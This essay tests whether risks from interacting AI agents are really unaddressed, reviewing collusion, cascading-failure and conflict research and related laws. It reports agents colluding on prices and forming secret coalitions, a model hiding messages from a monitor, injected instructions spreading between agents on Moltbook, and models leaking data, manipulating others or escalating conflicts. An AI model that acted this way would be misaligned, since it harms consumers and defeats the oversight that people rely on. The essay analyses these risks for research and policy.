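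*Trends of Randomized Clinical Trials Citing Prior Systematic Reviews, 2007-2021* reports that, among 4,003 trials, the share citing a systematic review rose from 35.5 per cent in 2007 and 2008 to 71.8 per cent from 2020 onward. Some funders and journals had by then begun to require authors to account for earlier evidence, but there were also more reviews to cite, so the cause of the rise is uncertain. Citing a review also doesn't prove that the author used it.

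### When a false gap leads to useful work

Someone could reply that false gaps do little harm, because science needs replication and few people get funding for it. A researcher who wrongly believes a question is new will test it again without bias towards the earlier answer. Another reader of The Scholarly Kitchen made a similar argument, writing that a modest amount of accidental repetition is no great loss.

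*Accumulating Research* (Clarke, Brice and Chalmers, 2014) collected reports containing more than 1,500 cumulative meta-analyses. In Kim and Hasford's summary, four reports showed that later trials challenged early favourable results, and two showed that later trials challenged unfavourable ones. But 22 showed that a review of existing research would have reduced the uncertainty. For streptokinase, which dissolves clots after a heart attack, the reduction in deaths was statistically significant by 1973, after eight trials with 2,432 patients. Another 25 trials then enrolled 34,542 patients and barely changed the estimate.

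Ker and Roberts, in *Exploring redundant research into the effect of tranexamic acid on surgical bleeding*, list three reasons why apparently redundant trials might be justified: bias in the earlier trials, random error, and doubt about whether the results apply to other patients. Each requires knowing about the earlier trials. A researcher who believes there are none can't set out to correct their flaws or study the patients they left out, and can repeat their design only by chance or habit. The later aprotinin trials are the clearest example of such repetition, because they kept measuring bleeding while nobody ran a trial large enough to study deaths.

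Even an accurate account of a research gap may not change what researchers study. In 2000 a review of ways to prevent pain from injections of the anaesthetic propofol questioned the need for more trials of new remedies and set out what remained worth studying. Researchers ran 136 further trials. According to Kim and Hasford, only 36 per cent of them followed the review's recommendations to compare a remedy with the best one known or to include children.

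Accidentally repeating earlier work does less harm where no patients are at risk. An independent proof of an old theorem may contain a new method, and a second test of a language model may reveal a change between versions. A redundant law has no such benefit and adds legal uncertainty.

### Error rates in AI governance

None of these studies sampled gap claims about AI governance, so their error rates can't be applied to those claims. The medical figures measure citation, the mathematical ones come from a list that one person curates, and the conservation ones depend on maps. But errors can arise in the same ways in AI governance, for example when readers treat one person's knowledge as everyone's, or when a count of studies includes some that could not answer the question.

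Even a careful collection of known mistakes would give a misleading ratio of false gaps to false coverage, because false gaps are easier to expose. One document is enough to disprove a claimed gap, and a language model can sometimes find that document in an afternoon. Exposing false coverage took a large trial for aprotinin and 2,167 management reports for nature reserves. A list of known errors in AI governance would therefore consist mostly of false gaps, even if false coverage were more common.

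Researchers could estimate how often gap claims are false by drawing 100 at random from policy reports published in 2023 and checking each against the laws, standards and papers that existed when it was made. Later sources shouldn't count, because a claim can be true when made and become false, as happened with the Council of Europe committee's 2020 statement that no treaty was specific to AI. If 20 of the 100 were false when made, the rate across all gap claims in those reports would probably lie between 13 and 29 per cent.

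Many claims would be too vague to check, like the 2026 analyst's conclusion that no instrument deals "coherently" with agents. If 40 of 100 claims were uncheckable and 20 of the other 60 were false, the error rate would be 33 per cent among checkable claims, but could be anywhere between 20 and 60 per cent among all 100. The researchers would also need a second sample, of risks that reports describe as covered, and enough time to find out whether anyone enforces the rules.

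## A worked example: are risks from interacting AI agents unaddressed?

People often make gap claims about the risks from interacting AI agents. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) called these risks "systematically underappreciated and understudied" in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. In a 2023 talk with the same title, Hammond had said that "not enough work is being done on this right now". *When Efficiency Backfires* (2026) describes a "largely unaddressed risk" in systems that combine several language models. The claim that a risk is "unaddressed" is easier to check than the claim that it is "understudied", which is a comparison and hard to refute.

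### Two testable claims

The claim tested here covers collusion, cascading failures and conflict. Hammond and colleagues define collusion as unwanted cooperation between AI systems, such as two sellers' agents keeping prices high. In a cascading failure, an error or a malicious instruction passes from one agent to the next. Hammond and colleagues define conflict broadly, as any outcome among agents with partly different goals that could be better for one agent without being worse for the others, so overfishing counts.

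The research claim is that, by 1 December 2026, nobody had published an experiment or field study of any of these risks among agents built on language models. The governance claim is that, on the same date, no law, standard or published guidance in the United States or the European Union, whether or not it was written with AI in mind, contained a specific measure against any of these risks.

Both claims leave out miscoordination, in which agents that share a goal still fail to achieve it. Hammond's team tested this with two versions of GPT-3.5, one trained on American rules for making way for emergency vehicles and the other on Indian rules. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while models without this training failed in 2 of 40.

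### Fourteen papers as a benchmark set

The benchmark set has fourteen papers. Hammond and colleagues cite three of them, all on conflict. Ten come from the reference lists of *SoK* (2026), which surveys attacks on multi-agent systems; *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026); and *Colosseum* (2026), which describes a way to audit collusion. The last is *From Spark to Fire* (2026), which studies how errors spread between agents.

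These sources are only partly independent. *Colosseum* cites Hammond's report, and Hammond co-wrote one of the collusion papers, so the set may favour the vocabulary of one group of researchers.

The fourteen papers include experiments on all three risks, so they refute the research claim without a search. They can still be used to test a search that someone might run to support a narrower claim. The table shows how many of them a title search finds. As before, an asterisk stands for any ending.

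| Risk | Papers in the set | "multi-agent" AND risk\* | "multi-agent" | "multi-agent" OR collu\* OR cascad\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collusion | 7 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Cascading failures | 4 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Conflict | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 14 | 1 | 7 | 11 |

A query using the obvious words from the claim finds one paper. The widest query has a relative recall of 0.79, but the three papers it misses are all about conflict: *Cooperate or Collapse*, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, and *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*. Adding "conflict" to the query would find none of them, because two describe the subject in terms of cooperation and the third in terms of escalation.

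A search of abstracts would do better than this one. Three papers are also too few to estimate recall precisely, since a query with a true recall of 0.63 would miss all three about one time in twenty. But anyone who ran this search, found nothing on conflict and reported a gap would have almost no evidence for it.

### Other names for the same risks

Economists, security researchers and financial regulators have studied these risks for longer than AI safety researchers have, mostly under other names.

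| Risk | Other names | Where they are common |
|---|---|---|
| Collusion | Algorithmic collusion, tacit coordination, supracompetitive pricing | Economics and competition law |
| Collusion through hidden messages | Steganography, covert channels | Computer security |
| Cascading failures | Flash crash, contagion, systemic risk | Finance |
| Cascading failures | Prompt infection, error propagation | Security and software engineering |
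| Conflict | Social dilemma, tragedy of the commons, bargaining failure, escalation | Game theory, economics and military studies |
| Any of the three | Emergent coordination, emergent behaviour | Complex systems research |

Some of these words also have unrelated meanings. In *When Efficiency Backfires*, a "cascade" is a way to save money in which a small model answers first and passes difficult questions to a larger one. The paper is relevant because it covers attacks on these systems, but many other papers on model cascades concern only cost. Bankers use "systemic risk" to mean a chain of failures. In the EU's AI Act, it means a large-scale risk from the most capable general-purpose models, and one model acting alone could cause it.

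*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) makes a more careful gap claim. To its authors' knowledge, it is the first study to focus on the full combination of AI, systemic risk and interaction between agents. The claim depends on the word "focus", because Hammond and colleagues had already written about failures that spread through networks of agents and become systemic. The paper acknowledges its overlap with their work, which lets readers judge how much is new.

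Chapter titles can also mislead. None of the eight chapters on particular risks in the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) mentions interacting agents in its title. But *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, cites the report's finding that interactions between agents introduce further risks.

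### Research on collusion

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 40 test suites for the safety of AI agents. Nine mainly cover risks among several agents, the most for any of its ten categories. That count alone doesn't show that these risks are well covered, because all nine suites run in closed test environments with a limited set of tools, and only two had passed peer review by early 2026.

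Three of the nine are mainly about collusion. ColludeBench audits agents in pricing, auctions, peer review and software connections. When its pricing agents colluded, consumer surplus (the difference between what buyers were willing to pay and what they paid) fell from 79.3 to zero. In *Colosseum*, agents meant to cooperate with a whole group formed secret coalitions, which increased the coalitions' advantage by 18.5 per cent. In MultiAgentFraudBench's simulations of scams on social platforms, collusion roughly doubled the rate of fraud.

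Agents can also collude without an overseer noticing. In an experiment described in Hammond's report, one model hid a message in ordinary text for another model to decode while an equally capable model watched. GPT-4 succeeded 26 per cent of the time and GPT-3.5 18 per cent. Both models are old, and the more capable one succeeded more often, so the rate for current models could be much higher.

The evidence from real markets concerns simpler software. Many German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms from 2017, and economists compared profit margins before and after. Hammond's team reports that margins rose 28 per cent in markets with two stations. Reid and colleagues cite the same economists as finding a rise of roughly 36 per cent in markets with two or three stations, probably in a later version of the study. The economists inferred which stations had bought the software from changes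 in how the stations set prices.

This is good evidence that pricing software can raise prices outside a simulation, but it doesn't count against a claim about agents built on language models. A comparable field study of those agents would need data from a marketplace where they set prices. The companies that hold those data have little reason to publish a study showing that their customers pay too much. Finding no such study is therefore only weak evidence that nobody has done one.

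### Research on cascading failures

Li and colleagues write that no test suite yet covers cascading failures between agents or coordination risks that emerge over a long time "in production multi-agent deployments". The quoted words may apply to both kinds of risk or only to the coordination risks.

Li's own catalogue suggests that cascading failures have had some testing, so the gap is smaller than it would be if nobody had tested them. PsySafe, one of the nine suites, gives one or more agents a malicious personality and measures whether dangerous behaviour spreads through the group. In its strongest attack, 98 to 100 per cent of runs involved dangerous behaviour, even when the task itself was safe. *SoK* also cites *ACIArena*, whose subtitle describes an evaluation of "agent cascading injection". It is therefore safer to repeat only the narrower claim that no suite tests these failures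 in systems that organisations actually use.

Research also covers causes and remedies. *From Spark to Fire* models how errors spread when agents collaborate, and reviews defences such as agents that check others' work and software that looks for unusual message patterns. It also discusses a system that can fail even without an attacker. After an airline cancels a flight, several agents rebook parts of a trip at the same time, and nothing checks the whole itinerary or undoes conflicting bookings.

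Tests in real use may be lacking because there are few systems of interacting agents to test. Reid's team consulted people at online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups in 2026 and found that few organisations deliberately connected their agents across business functions. The main exception was coding tools, where one agent hands subtasks to others. The selection of companies was small, but the finding suggests that some of the missing research will become possible only as more organisations connect their agents.

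### Research on conflict

Going by Li and colleagues' descriptions, none of the nine test suites is mainly about conflict. MAGPIE comes closest. In its 200 tasks, agents have to share enough information to finish a job while keeping some of it private. Gemini 2.5 Pro leaked up to half of the sensitive information despite instructions not to, and manipulated others in 38 per cent of cases.

The papers the title search missed fill much of this apparent gap. In GovSim, the simulation introduced by *Cooperate or Collapse*, language models share a fishery, a pasture or a limited capacity to absorb pollution. With neutral instructions, they usually depleted the resource quickly, although a sustainable strategy was available. In the experiments on military decisions, models controlled eight imaginary nations. All five models tested showed some form of escalation, even when the scenario started neutral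 and peaceful options were available.

Work on remedies is harder to assess. In February 2025, Hammond and colleagues reported that methods for teaching AI agents to reward one another for cooperating worked mostly in simple games, and that nobody had yet transferred them to language models or real settings. The field is busy and this claim is almost two years old, so it needs a new search before anyone repeats it.

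Conflict may also be studied as part of other risks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) collects comments from the 272-expert survey used in the federal study. One expert called multi-agent systems "more a catalyst of other risks" than a risk in their own right. Another suspected that they could be a main route by which people lose control of AI. If so, a study of loss of control may contain evidence about interacting agents even if they are not its subject.

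### AI-specific documents

Nine of the 684 federal documents in the US study mention multi-agent risks, and one has detailed measures. Hung and colleagues suggest that these risks get little attention because regulators have no established category for them, and because it is unsettled what contracts agents can make and who is accountable for the harm they do. They cite Hammond's report for the legal point, so an analyst who quoted both works as separate support for it would count one argument twice.

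The Eticas crosswalk adds little evidence here, because the agentic category that Galdon Clavell and colleagues use also includes risks from single agents. The five frameworks with close matches are worth reading, but the matches don't show that they cover risks from interacting agents.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act is relevant, although it doesn't use the word "agent". It requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those that arise from interaction with people or other systems. This covers part of the risk of cascading failure, but only for high-risk systems. As of 1 December 2026, nobody had to comply with it yet, and for the uses on the Act's list it takes effect in December 2027.

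The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is harder to grade. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act's duties for the most capable models. An appendix lists model tendencies that can be sources of systemic risk, including "colluding" with other AI systems and miscoordination or conflict with them. Signatories have to analyse the sources of the risks they identify, so the item has some effect. But the code sets no particular test or limit for collusion, so a strict grader would call this a mention.

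### Four ways to keep prices high

General law on collusion is much older. To see how far it reaches, suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road, and each lets an AI agent set its prices.

If the owners agree to keep prices high and tell their agents to do it, they break section 1 of the Sherman Act in the United States and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union in the EU, even though software carries out the agreement. The United States enforced section 1 in such a case in 2015, when a seller of posters on Amazon's marketplace pleaded guilty to fixing prices with competitors through pricing algorithms.

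Suppose instead that both stations buy pricing software from one supplier, which uses each station's private data to advise the other. The US Justice Department sued RealPage in 2024 over similar software for landlords, and RealPage agreed in 2025 to a settlement that restricts how it uses competing landlords' data. A California law in force since January 2026 bans using a "common pricing algorithm" as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, and bans coercing others to adopt the prices it recommends. New York banned landlords from setting rents with software that coordinates rents among them, and RealPage challenged that law in court.

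In another version, the agents exchange messages and settle on a price without either owner knowing. The law prohibits agreements between companies, so a court would have to decide whether the agents' messages count as one. As with the offence of unauthorised access in the Medicare case, a rule exists but how it applies is unclear.

Finally, the agents may never communicate. Each observes the other's prices, learns that the other always matches price cuts, and stops making them. Without an agreement, this is generally lawful in the United States and Europe. California's law would not change that, even if both agents used the same model, because it requires a conspiracy or coercion. The US ban on "unfair methods of competition" is broader and might reach some cases. Regulators can also consider the danger of such pricing when they review mergers. Neither is a clear prohibition.

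Lawmakers did not overlook this. Courts have long declined to punish parallel pricing by people, partly because they can't sensibly order a seller to ignore a competitor's public prices. An advocate of a new rule would need to argue that pricing by agents should be treated differently, perhaps because agents make parallel pricing common in markets where human sellers could not sustain it. The German evidence supports that argument for simple algorithms.

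Voluntary guidance is unlikely to fill this gap, because the companies whose agents collude usually benefit while consumers bear the cost, as Reid and colleagues point out. Reid and colleagues therefore suggest that marketplaces monitor prices across all sellers and make safeguards a condition of taking part.

### Circuit breakers

Finance has the strongest rules on cascading failures. In the flash crash of May 2010, US shares lost about $1 trillion in value and recovered most of it within minutes. Algorithmic trading contributed to the fall. US exchanges now halt all trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent below its previous close, again at 13 per cent, and for the rest of the day at 20 per cent. These circuit breakers halted trading four times in March 2020.

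Brokers that connect to the exchanges must also have controls that block erroneous or excessive orders. Knight Capital lost about $460 million in 45 minutes in 2012 when faulty software sent millions of orders, and in 2013 it paid a $12 million penalty for breaking this rule. EU law has similar requirements for algorithmic traders and exchanges. None of these rules depends on whether a person, an old program or a language model chose the trade, so they are enforced provisions that also cover AI agents.

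They apply only to financial markets. Reid and colleagues describe an insurance market in which many shoppers' agents switch to the cheapest insurer at once. The insurer responds to the surge by raising its price, and the agents all move to the next one. This market has no exchange that could halt trading. According to Reid's team, no standards body had brought platform operators together to build a circuit breaker that works across platforms, and it was unclear what legal protection an operator would have for triggering one.

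No single body of law covers conflict. Many governments set catch quotas for fisheries, and a quota limits a boat whether a person or an agent decides where it fishes. So a law that doesn't mention AI can already prevent the overfishing that GovSim simulates. Bargaining, pollution and military escalation fall under other laws, and each would need its own analysis before anyone could call the whole risk unregulated.

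### Guidance for agents

Reid and colleagues list four pieces of guidance under the heading "Single-agent guidance". They come from Singapore's technology regulator, the US think tank IAPS, Australia's cybersecurity agency with its Five Eyes partners, and OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security. However, OWASP's list of the ten main risks for agentic applications has separate entries for insecure communication between agents and for cascading failures, with recommended measures. These provisions are specific, although voluntary. An analyst who relied on the heading would miss them and give all four pieces of guidance a zero on interacting agents.

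In January 2026, NIST published a request for information on the security of AI agents, which included a question about threats specific to multi-agent systems. This counts as a mention because the request doesn't require anyone to do anything. If it leads to guidance, that guidance would need its own grade.

Reid's own study is a borderline case. It describes dozens of specific controls, such as tracing the origin of each instruction as it passes between agents, but the team says it doesn't prescribe any of them. On a scale that counts recommended practices as provisions, one grader could score the study as a provision and another as a mention.

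| Rule or document | What it reaches | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Sherman Act, section 1, and EU Article 101 | Agreements between competitors, including those carried out by software | Enforced provision |
| California's 2025 pricing law | Shared algorithms used in a conspiracy or forced on others | Provision with penalties |
| New York's 2025 rent law | Software that coordinates landlords' rents | Provision, challenged in court |
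| US circuit breakers and broker controls | Cascades on stock exchanges | Enforced provision |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Errors from interaction between high-risk systems and others | Provision, not yet in application |
| EU code of practice | Collusion and conflict as sources of larger risks | Mention, with a duty to analyse |
| OWASP list | Cascading failures and communication between agents | Voluntary provision |
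| NIST request for information | Security of systems of several agents | Mention |

These grades are provisional and based on the main terms of each rule. A lawyer would need to read a rule's current text and any court decisions on it before anyone published a claim that depended on its grade.

### Incidents on Moltbook

Moltbook is a social network for AI agents. Researchers found 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant malicious instructions in its posts, including 60 duplicate posts from a single source. These attempts show that people or agents are trying to start cascades outside the laboratory, but the count doesn't measure how many agents obeyed the instructions or passed them on.

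The incident is better evidence of a problem with identity. Security researchers traced the platform's more than 1.5 million agents to only about 17,000 human owners, or roughly 88 each. Reid and colleagues report that no widely trusted organisation issues identities to agents on the open internet. If an agent caused harm, the victim might not be able to find out whom to sue, which would make even a law that plainly prohibited the harm hard to enforce.

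### The claim rewritten

| Part of the original claim | Result |
|---|---|
| Nobody has studied collusion, cascading failures or conflict among language-model agents | False for all three |
| Nobody has measured them in ordinary commercial use | Possible, but no tested search supports it yet |
| No rule reaches collusion | False for agreements and some shared software; survives for separate agents that raise prices without an agreement |
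| No rule reaches cascading failures | False on stock exchanges; survives for halts across platforms |
| No rule reaches conflict | False for some shared resources; otherwise unsettled |

For research, the evidence supports the claim that none of the 40 agent safety test suites that Li and colleagues catalogued up to early 2026 tests interacting agents in a live deployment. This claim doesn't cover studies that aren't test suites.

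The governance claim also has to be narrower. In December 2026, US and EU competition law, including California's new pricing law, did not clearly prohibit separately owned pricing agents from arriving at high prices without agreement or coercion. As of August 2026, Reid and colleagues knew of no arrangement for stopping a failure that spreads between agents on different platforms.

A single test suite run on commercial agents before Li's search ended would refute the research claim, while a later one would only make it out of date. A court ruling that agents reach an agreement when they respond to each other's prices would overturn the claim about competition law, as would a statute that banned such pricing whether or not anyone agreed to it. For cascading failures, the relevant evidence would be an agreement between platform operators on who can order a halt and when. It may exist as a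 contract between a few companies, which no search of laws or research papers would find.
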